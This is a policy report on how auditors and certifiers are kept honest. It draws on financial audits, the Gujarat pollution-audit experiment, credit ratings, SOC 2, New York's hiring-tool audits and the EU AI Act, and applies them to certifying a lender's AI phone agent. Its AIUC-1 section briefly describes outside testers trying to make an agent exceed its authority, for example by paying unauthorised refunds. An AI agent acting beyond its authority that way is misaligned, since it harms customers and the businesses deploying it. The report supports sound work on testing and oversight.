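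In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but the Senate removed that provision. The board's budget then fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%, according to Canadian Accountant. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls.

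The PCAOB has substantial means to police auditors, with a $350 million budget for 2027 that awaits the SEC's approval. Under the five-year plan that Umesh (2026) describes in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, inspectors would spot deficient audits sooner, and enforcement would concentrate on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That focus may suit accounting, but under a similar policy, an auditor of AI systems could overlook missed hardship cases with little fear of punishment.

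### Wirecard and the British reforms

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had audited it for about a decade. Wirecard claimed that trustees in Asia held much of the money in bank accounts. According to the Financial Times, EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly about up to €1 billion of this money for more than three years, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. The fraud was exposed when two Philippine banks, asked about later balances, replied that the documents for those balances were false.

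EY was formally independent of Wirecard, but it accepted evidence that Wirecard could control. An AI auditor who relies on a vendor's unsigned logs takes the same risk. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and, probably more damagingly, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest entities.

Carillion, a British construction company, went bankrupt in January 2018, less than a year after KPMG had approved its accounts. Four official reviews followed the scandal. John Kingman's review found that the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, was unfit for purpose and lacked clear legal authority, according to Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform*. The competition authority's review proposed that the largest audit firms run their audit and consulting businesses separately, and that big companies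 hire two auditors who would share responsibility.

The eventual bill contained only a fraction of these ideas, according to AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform*. It would have replaced the FRC with a stronger regulator and extended the strictest audit rules to large private companies. The government dropped it in January 2026. It said that economic growth and less red tape came first, that audits had improved since 2018, and that Parliament was short of time, according to Mondaq's *Audit reform*. The minister still promises to give the FRC a proper legal basis "as soon as parliamentary time allows", according to ICAEW's *Government abandons audit reform bill*. Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026) reports that the FRC welcomed that promise, while the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors called the decision to drop the bill deeply disappointing.

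The government had some reason to cite improvement, since the four largest firms had already agreed with the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) to separate their audit businesses without waiting for a law. But eight years after Carillion collapsed, companies in Britain, the United States and Germany still choose their own auditors.

### An experiment with assigned auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when firms don't choose and pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a certification that they had to renew every two years and could lose for a false report. No audit firm could audit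 the same plant for more than three years in a row. This rule was stricter than in the United States, where Congress had rejected compulsory rotation of audit firms even though three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of it.

Even so, the factories, the auditors and the board all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently inventing the measurements.

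The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system that ran for two years, and the rest kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

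The researchers also had engineers re-check a sample of the plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of particle readings as just under the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19% in the engineers' re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

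The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't come from hiring more honest auditors, since the same firms that understated pollution for paying clients reported more truthfully when the client no longer chose them.

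Six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

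The board's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading exceeded the limit by less than 50%. Accurate audits changed what factories did only where someone was likely to act on them. A similar audit of the lender's agent might find every missed hardship case and still change nothing if no supervisor acted on the findings.

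Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers had not randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues expect each change to work badly alone. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody re-checked them. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor more business.

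Research funds paid for the pool, so the experiment also did not settle who would pay in the long run. The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. The experiment ran for two years, which may be too short for auditors and re-checkers to start colluding. Gujarat's pollution board still found the results persuasive enough to adopt random assignment in 2015.

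### Making the users pay

A simpler idea is to charge the people who rely on the assessment. Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, used to do this by selling their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

For four years, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P did not. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during those years, then rose to match them after S&P also began charging issuers. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, either because it could expect higher fees or because the issuer was a weaker credit. This pattern is hard to explain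 as a general change in S&P's methods.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults after the change, possibly because issuers tell more to agencies they pay. More recent evidence is mixed. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. It finds that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

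Investors have interests too, since someone who already owns a bond would rather not see its rating fall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which clients' positions biased the ratings, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. A lender that paid for an audit of its vendor's agent would be in a similar position. It would want to hear about every fault before signing the contract, but might prefer a clean report a year later, when the agent was answering most of its calls. Having the lender pay instead of the vendor therefore doesn't avoid this problem, but the arrangement in Gujarat did, because the payer had no stake in the result and chose the auditor by lot.

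### What would work for AI

Gujarat's re-checks worked because both sides measured the same pollutant, at the same outlet, against a numerical limit. Accountants also have detailed standards, and they can establish whether cash is in the bank, but they still argue over what a loan is worth. Compliance with the lender's identity rule is about as clear-cut as a cash balance, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether a call came under the hardship rule.

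Re-checks deter dishonest auditors much less until someone has settled what counts as a violation, because vague criteria make softened findings easier to defend. Suppose a central body re-checks 20% of audits in the earlier example. If a re-check always exposes a softened finding, the expected penalty is $100,000, more than the $60,000 at stake. If the auditor can defend half of the softened findings as matters of judgement, effective detection falls to 10% and the expected penalty to $50,000, so softening findings is profitable again.

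In the meantime, auditors could use a format from accounting, the agreed-upon procedures report, in which the accountant carries out specified tests and reports the results without giving an opinion. For the hardship rule, the auditor could report how often the agent transferred callers who mentioned losing a job, and leave readers to decide whether that rate is good enough. A re-checker could then verify the count.

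An audit of an AI agent is easier to re-check than an audit of a factory's emissions in one respect. The agent's calls can be kept on file, so a re-checker can grade exactly the calls the auditor graded, whereas emissions change from day to day and a second reading never measures quite the same thing. Repeating staged calls is harder than regrading recorded ones, because the vendor would have to keep the audited version of the agent available after replacing it.

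Limits on consulting by financial auditors can apply to AI auditors with little change. A firm that wrote an agent's instructions shouldn't audit how well they work, and accredited certifiers of AI management systems already face a similar ban. Rotating auditors is harder to justify while so few people can do the work, since each new auditor has to learn the system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where that learning is expensive. A bank's audit committee could hire the AI auditor, but a young vendor may have no independent directors to form such a committee.

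Random assignment requires a pool of competent auditors and someone with the power to impose one on a firm. Bank supervisors have that power over lenders more often than over the lenders' vendors. Licensing AI auditors, as some have proposed, might create the pool. A supervisor could start by re-checking a random fifth of the audits it receives and publishing each audit firm's error rate, since an inspectorate on the PCAOB's scale would make little sense for a market this small.

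Financial auditors' failures can also come to light without a system designed to detect them, as they did when Enron and Wirecard ran out of money. Missed hardship cases don't expose an auditor in this way, so catching a lenient one would depend almost entirely on re-checks.

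## The commercial market for AI audits and certificates

Firms already sell audits and certificates for AI agents, but in most cases no one systematically re-checks the auditors. A vendor can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the way it manages AI, or it can hire accountants. PwC (2025) launched its Assurance for AI service in June 2025, and Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* advertises agreed-upon procedures on how well a model performs. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, wants its members to do more of this work. Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance there, argues in the Journal of Accountancy that accountants have the credibility and skills for it.

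AIUC-1, written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is the closest product to a certificate for the lender's phone agent. AIUC is a start-up that plans to sell certification and insurance together. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in July 2025 with $15 million of seed funding.

### What AIUC-1 asks of an agent

The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. AIUC attached them to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. The submission gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The vendor shows how it restricts the agent's tools, caps the size or rate of transactions, and logs every tool call. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its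 authority. A report records the pass criteria, findings, fixes and any retest results.

This comes much closer to testing governance behaviour than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does, because someone attacks the agent. Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. They would cover some rules in the lender's policy better than others.

| The lender's rule | Closest AIUC-1 requirements | What they leave open |
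|---|---|---|
| No account data before an identity check | Prevent leaks of personal data; limit data access by task and role; outside tests of tool calls | Which details count as a valid check |
| No announcement of loan decisions | Prevent out-of-scope outputs; outside tests for them | Whether the vendor has put loan decisions out of scope |
| Hardship cases go to a person | Outside tests for "customer-defined risk"; flag high-risk outputs for human review (optional) | Whether anyone listed a missed hardship case as a risk |

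The outside tests cover the hardship rule least well. They cover risks on the vendor's own list, and a vendor that sells to airlines and shops as well as lenders may never have considered hardship. The requirement also concerns high-risk outputs, but an agent that fails to transfer a borrower may not say anything objectionable. A lender that wants this rule tested would have to get it added to the list before the tests begin.

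None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate, so two agents could hold the same certificate with quite different failure rates on the identity check. A buyer would need the test results to tell them apart.

### Who does the work

An AIUC-1 assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited. AIUC's staff first gather policies and technical documents and look for gaps. They then help the vendor close them, which can include updating policies and building missing safeguards. Next, AIUC tests the agent. The outside auditor then decides whether the evidence meets the standard, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

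An accredited certifier of AI management systems may not advise its clients in this way. The separate auditor reduces the conflict of interest in reviewing the paperwork, but AIUC runs the technical tests itself.

Sensiba, which audits for AIUC-1, says it reviews production code, configuration and logs, so an auditor could notice if the tested agent differed from the one customers use. But the vendor controls those logs, so AIUC's own test results are better evidence.

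In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data flows. The vendor also picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies paid by the companies they rate.

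AIUC's founders reply that insurance has the opposite effect, because losses on certified agents would fall on AIUC. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk. This argument has some merit, since an ordinary auditor loses nothing when a client's agent leaks a bank balance, unless someone sues the auditor or stops hiring it.

The strength of the argument depends on who pays the claims. Kvist says in an announcement by ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, that leading insurers offer cover to vendors that earn the certificate. If those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC risks only future business by issuing a lax certificate. The incentive also applies only to insured losses. A borrower who never hears about hardship help is unlikely to make a claim, so even an insurer that paid for every leak would have no financial reason to look for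 missed transfers.

AIUC, which discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled at a particular bank. It also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers could become a "source of correlated false confidence".

### Who has a certificate

Press releases suggest that uptake grew quickly in 2026. Nearly every announcement claims a first of some kind, as is typical of a young market. In February, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Fieldguide (2026), whose software accountants use for audits, followed in May with Schellman as its auditor. KPMG calls itself the first of the four largest accounting firms with a certified AI capability. In November, the software company BlackLine said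 that it was the first agentic platform for financial operations to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

The supply of auditors has grown as well. Schellman (2026) was the only auditor in February. Coalfire (2026) gained provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) moved to full accreditation in November. The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 to its registry of assessed services in June, and BSI offers AIUC-1 alongside its older certificates (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). More auditors should bring prices down, but they also make it easier for a vendor to find a lenient one, and AIUC would have to catch that itself.

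ElevenLabs gives the most detail about the tests. Its agents went through 5,835 of them in 14 risk categories, and the company says the results confirmed their robustness. The announcement doesn't give the number of failures. Spread evenly, the tests come to about 417 per category. If an agent passed all 417 and the tests were independent, the rule of three would put its failure rate in that category below about 0.7%. Attack scripts tend to resemble one another, so the real upper bound is probably higher. The tests are respectable evidence that the agents resist known attacks, but only weak evidence about rare failures.

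A certificate for a platform also provides little information about what customers build on it. ElevenLabs, which has more than three million voice agents in use, tells customers that building on its platform takes an agent up to 75% of the way to certification. One customer got its own certificate, for an agent that answers property enquiries, in four weeks. The rest would include much of what matters to the lender, such as its instructions to the agent and the link to its customer records.

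A certificate can still be useful to a buyer who asks for details. Zeltser suggests asking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and requesting the latest quarterly test results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A better test of AIUC-1 as a whole would compare how often certified and uncertified agents break the same rules. AIUC and its insurers will eventually have claims data that could help with that comparison, if they publish it.

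### Pairing the certificate with an accountant's report

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports their claim that it is the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2.

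SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. The AICPA writes the criteria. The report must cover security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often between three and twelve months, and lists any failures. For example, if the phone agent's vendor requires two people to approve every change to the agent's instructions, the accountant preparing a Type 2 report would check a sample of changes for both approvals.

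SOC 2 and AIUC-1 fit together reasonably well, because SOC 2 doesn't cover what an agent tells callers, and the pairing links AIUC-1 to a profession whose members can lose their licences.

| | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | AIUC | The AICPA |
| Who defines the scope | The vendor | The vendor |
| Who tests | AIUC tests the agent; an auditor examines the controls | An accounting firm examines the controls |
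| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The vendor | The vendor |
| Who checks the auditor | AIUC, through accreditation | State licensing boards, and peer review by another accounting firm |
| What the vendor receives | A certificate | An opinion, with a description of the controls and tests |

The joint offering could improve matters in the fifth row. How much it helps depends on whether the accountant takes professional responsibility for AIUC's test results or only for the controls around them, and a lender should ask which. The fourth row doesn't change, because the vendor still pays everyone involved.

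The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

### The accusations against Delve

SOC 2 had credibility problems before the joint offering. Software start-ups now automate much of the preparation for an audit. Their products connect to a client's systems, collect evidence and draft documents for the auditor. Many of these start-ups also introduce the client to an audit firm.

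In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former customer accused one of these start-ups, Delve, of selling fake compliance. The writer had obtained 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and said that 493 contained near-identical text. The writer also alleged that Delve prepared the auditors' conclusions in advance and that the audit firms signed them with little checking.

TechCrunch reported both the accusations and Delve's denial. Delve said that it doesn't issue reports, that independent, licensed auditors reach their own opinions, and that it supplies templates as its competitors do. Delve and Y Combinator, which had invested in it, parted ways in April, but that doesn't establish that the accusations were true.

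Similar text is weaker evidence than the number makes it seem, because the criteria are the same for every company, much of an auditor's opinion is standard wording, and small software firms that rent the same cloud services have similar controls. Identical descriptions of different companies would be more worrying, and so would a long run of audits that found no exceptions. If each honest Type 2 audit had even a 10% chance of finding an exception, the chance that 100 independent audits would find none is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

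That calculation requires access to all 100 reports. A lender that asks its vendor for a SOC 2 report sees only one, and it may look good. Companies normally share these reports in confidence, so the pattern that the anonymous writer described, whatever its explanation, became public only through a leak. A supervisor that collected the AI audit reports of every lender it oversees could routinely run this sort of check.

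The profession knew that speed had become a selling point. Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC's credibility. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has issued guidance to help peer reviewers, who check other accounting firms' work, identify risks in SOC 2 engagements. According to CertPro, a compliance firm, the AICPA wants auditors to adapt their tests to each client and planned to expand its oversight of these peer reviews from 1 June 2026. These steps are sensible, but peer review normally takes place only every three years, so an audit firm can sign many reports between reviews.

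AIUC-1 has an advantage here, because filling in a template can't replace running 5,000 tests on the agent. It shares the other weakness, since vendors will be drawn to auditors who promise to finish in four weeks instead of eight.

### What happened when New York made audits compulsory

All of these products are voluntary, but New York City requires some employers to buy an AI audit. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

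The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people in each category of sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected category. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require the employer to act on a low one, although publishing a low ratio could lead to a discrimination claim under other laws.

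A team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University published the main compliance study, *Null Compliance*, in 2024. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports for 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates for 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. A firm whose recruiters treat the tool's score as one factor among several, and give it no more weight than the others, can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Outsiders can't distinguish a firm that uses no tool from one that has concluded the law doesn't apply or one that ignores the law, which is what the researchers meant by "null compliance".

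A companion study by Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues drew on interviews with 16 people who worked on or around the audits. It concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms such as "independent auditor" unclear. Auditors also struggled to get data from the employers and vendors that controlled it, which limited the value of their formal independence.

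Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, published a review of the city department responsible for the law. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two about these tools. The city's helpline sent 75% of the comptroller's test calls about the law to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies.

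The gap between 1 and 17 matters more than the low number of published audits, because both teams were looking at the same firms. It suggests that a compulsory audit achieves little if the authority enforcing it doesn't know how to check. Relying on complaints was a more basic mistake, because rejected applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

A bank supervisor would start from a better position because it already has a list of the firms it oversees and can require each one to declare its AI agents, including any the firm considers exempt. That requirement would have removed most of the uncertainty in *Null Compliance*.

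### Laboratories and certificates for hospital AI

People in American healthcare tried to build a market around shared laboratories. In December 2023, Nigam Shah of Stanford and colleagues, including officials from the Food and Drug Administration and the health department's technology office, proposed a national network of these laboratories in the medical journal JAMA. Each laboratory would test AI tools on patient data the developers hadn't seen and report how well the tools worked for different groups of patients. Most hospitals don't have the staff to do this themselves, so pooling the work looked efficient.

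The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospital systems and technology companies, set out to certify testing laboratories. Its 2024 draft rules drew on ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for such laboratories, and required each one to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. CHAI also drafted a model card that developers could fill in for buyers.

Republican members of Congress objected to CHAI's membership in 2024, worried that large companies and hospital systems would end up judging their smaller competitors. Several likely hosts for laboratories were academic hospitals that develop their own AI tools. Disclosure rules only partly address these conflicts of interest, because a start-up that knows its assessor sells a rival product may still reasonably want a different assessor. In 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, made clear that the Trump administration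 did not back CHAI as an industry regulator.

A more fundamental objection is that a good result in one place may not carry over to another. Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. It scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's documents had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83.

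The study shows the value of outside testing, since the supplier's figures had been far too flattering. It also shows that a tool has to be tested at the hospital where it is used, because hospitals differ in their patients, their record-keeping and how early their doctors suspect sepsis. Shah and Michael Pencina, who both worked on the JAMA proposal, had argued in another 2023 article that hospitals should replace one-off external validation with repeated local validation. The two positions are compatible if the laboratory screens out bad tools and each hospital then tests the rest on its own patients. Small hospitals would still need help with local testing, which was the problem the laboratories were meant to solve.

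The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 American healthcare organisations, took a different approach with CHAI's help. In guidance published in September 2025, they asked hospitals to have an AI policy, protect patients' data, monitor AI tools after installation, assess bias, report safety events and train staff. They planned to follow this with a voluntary certification. Because this is management-system certification, it would show that a hospital monitors its sepsis model, but not how many cases the model misses.

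The Joint Commission's reach makes such a scheme easy to spread, but its record on outcomes is modest. In 2018 Miranda Lam and colleagues compared more than 4 million patients at accredited American hospitals and at hospitals reviewed by state inspectors. Among patients with the medical conditions studied, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for significance. For surgery the rate was 2.4% in both groups. The study suggests that a paid private accreditor adds little for patients beyond what a public inspector provides. It can't show that accreditation is useless, because state inspection is also outside review.

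### Why Britain held back from certifying auditors

The British government reviewed the whole market and decided it was too early to certify the people working in it. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, September 2025) starts from the concern that buyers can't tell good assurance from bad.

A government study released in November 2024 found that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, though only 84 specialised in it. Together they contributed about £1 billion a year to the economy. The study forecast a market of around £6.5 billion by 2035. Ten months later, the roadmap put the potential at £18.8 billion if the government and industry removed the barriers to growth. The gap between the two figures mostly shows how uncertain future demand is.

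The department considered supporting three ways to guarantee quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. All three need standards to measure against, and the department judged that neither the standards nor the profession was mature enough. There was no agreed account of what an AI auditor should know, and a certificate for a method could quickly go out of date or entrench a poor method. The department postponed professional certification, although it saw this as the most promising eventual route.

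The department planned to start with a consortium of industry bodies and other experts, which would write a voluntary code of ethics, then a framework of the skills auditors need, and work out what information firms should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

The caution is reasonable. Certifying auditors who can't reliably measure a violation rate would mislead buyers, and a careless official scheme might do more harm than a careless private one because people would trust it more. But BSI already sells both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC certification, so British lenders will be choosing among certificates before there is an official view of who is competent to audit AI.

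The government could narrow that gap without certifying anyone. It could require firms that sell AI assurance to publish their methods, the number of systems they have assessed and the share that failed. If an auditor had passed all of its last 100 clients, a buyer could then ask whether its audits were rigorous.

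## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than Britain and made assessment compulsory for some AI systems. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, forbids a provider to sell a "high-risk" system until it has been assessed against the Act's requirements. Providers normally do this assessment themselves for systems that score borrowers or price life insurance.

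A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. Annex III to the Act lists sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. Annex I lists older EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Providers can sell other AI systems without a conformity assessment.

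Article 43 sets out who does the assessment. The EU amended it in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise it must hire a notified body. For every other use in Annex III, the provider follows a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (European Commission, *Article 43*). For products, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added.

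### How a provider assesses itself

Suppose a vendor sells lenders a model that scores loan applicants. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* gives the vendor three tasks. It first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act, which requires written procedures on matters such as testing, data and incident reporting. It then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the model meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the model after sale match the documentation.

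The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the model's compliance. It must keep the declaration and the supporting documentation for ten years in case an authority requests them. It also adds the CE mark, in digital form if the product is software, and registers the model in a public EU database. The entry includes the model's purpose, the kind of data it uses, a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use, but not the supporting documentation.

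This is a supplier's declaration backed by law. The Act specifies the topics the vendor must cover, and a vendor that skips the work risks a fine. But the Act sets no minimum number of tests and no maximum error rate. The vendor must state the model's accuracy in the instructions, but decides for itself whether that accuracy is good enough.

The procedure also ends once the vendor has signed. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Annex VI has no equivalent of the follow-up audits that notified bodies carry out. The vendor must still monitor its model after sale, but no outside assessor has to check that it does.

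A lender that builds its own scoring model is the provider and goes through the same steps, but the Act treats most of its quality management duties as met if the lender complies with the EU's internal governance rules for financial firms.

### What a notified body does

Suppose a company sells a system that recognizes known fraudsters' faces in a crowd, and must use a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the company to apply to a body of its choice and submit its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system. The company must also declare in writing that it hasn't made the same application to another body, which prevents it from getting two assessments and using the more favorable one. A company that fails can still apply elsewhere, but the Act requires notified bodies to tell one another about refusals.

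The notified body assesses the company's quality management system and then the AI system's documentation. If necessary, it gets full access to the company's training and test data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the company's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate ones itself. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after every other reasonable way of checking has failed.

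If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. If it fails, the body must give detailed reasons, and a company whose training data caused the failure must retrain the system before applying again. After a pass, the company signs the declaration, adds the CE mark with the body's identification number, and registers the system. The body then carries out periodic audits, during which it may retest the system. The company must tell the body about any planned change that could affect compliance.

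These access rights are far better than most AI auditors can negotiate. The certificate also covers a particular system as well as the organisation behind it. But the assessment starts from the provider's own documents, and a body that finds the provider's tests satisfactory does not have to run its own.

### Four systems under the rules

| System | Why it is high-risk | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
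|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | Annex III, point 5(b) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Life-insurance pricing model | Annex III, point 5(c) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification | Annex III, point 1 | A notified body, or the provider if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic imaging software | EU medical-device law, listed in Annex I | A notified body | 2 August 2028 |

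The credit scoring entry covers only systems that evaluate individuals, not companies. The insurance entry covers life and health policies, so a model that prices car insurance needs no conformity assessment. According to a recital in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, neither do systems provided for by EU law to detect financial fraud or calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Legislators recognised in the same recital that scoring systems may discriminate between groups or carry on old patterns of discrimination, but they left the provider to check for this.

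Remote biometric identification systems would need assessment by a notified body today. The choice between self-assessment and a notified body depends on harmonised standards for the system itself, and the only harmonised standard the EU appears to have cited so far covers quality management. If standards for the system arrive before December 2027, companies that follow them can assess themselves, so progress on standards will probably mean fewer outside assessments. If a system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs a notified body, a public market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules for products on sale and in use, takes that role.

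Software that detects tumours on scans is a medical device. EU device law requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software, and that requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. The device procedure also covers the AI Act's requirements, so the manufacturer doesn't need a second assessment. Team-NB, an association of medical-device notified bodies, confirms that the omnibus left this integrated procedure in place.

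The omnibus changed what the notified body has to examine. Before the amendment, some product laws let the body assess a product without examining its maker's quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this is inadequate for AI because nobody can fully predict a system's behaviour from a single inspection, so it matters how the maker handles unexpected behaviour. They feared that the Commission's draft would create the opposite problem, with the body assessing the maker's procedures but not the AI system. The final text requires both assessments.

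Device law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, even some in the highest risk class. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, AI in those devices therefore isn't high-risk under the Act, so its maker is also exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements. Other products may also lose a little protection, because by August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit where a product law already gives equal protection.

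### Whether the lender's phone agent is covered

The phone agent answers questions, sends forms and transfers calls, none of which is a high-risk use on either list. Confirming that a caller is who they claim to be isn't remote biometric identification, even if the agent does it by voice. The vendor therefore needs no conformity assessment, CE mark or registration. Since August 2026 the vendor has had to make sure callers know they are talking to a machine, but nobody has to certify that it does so.

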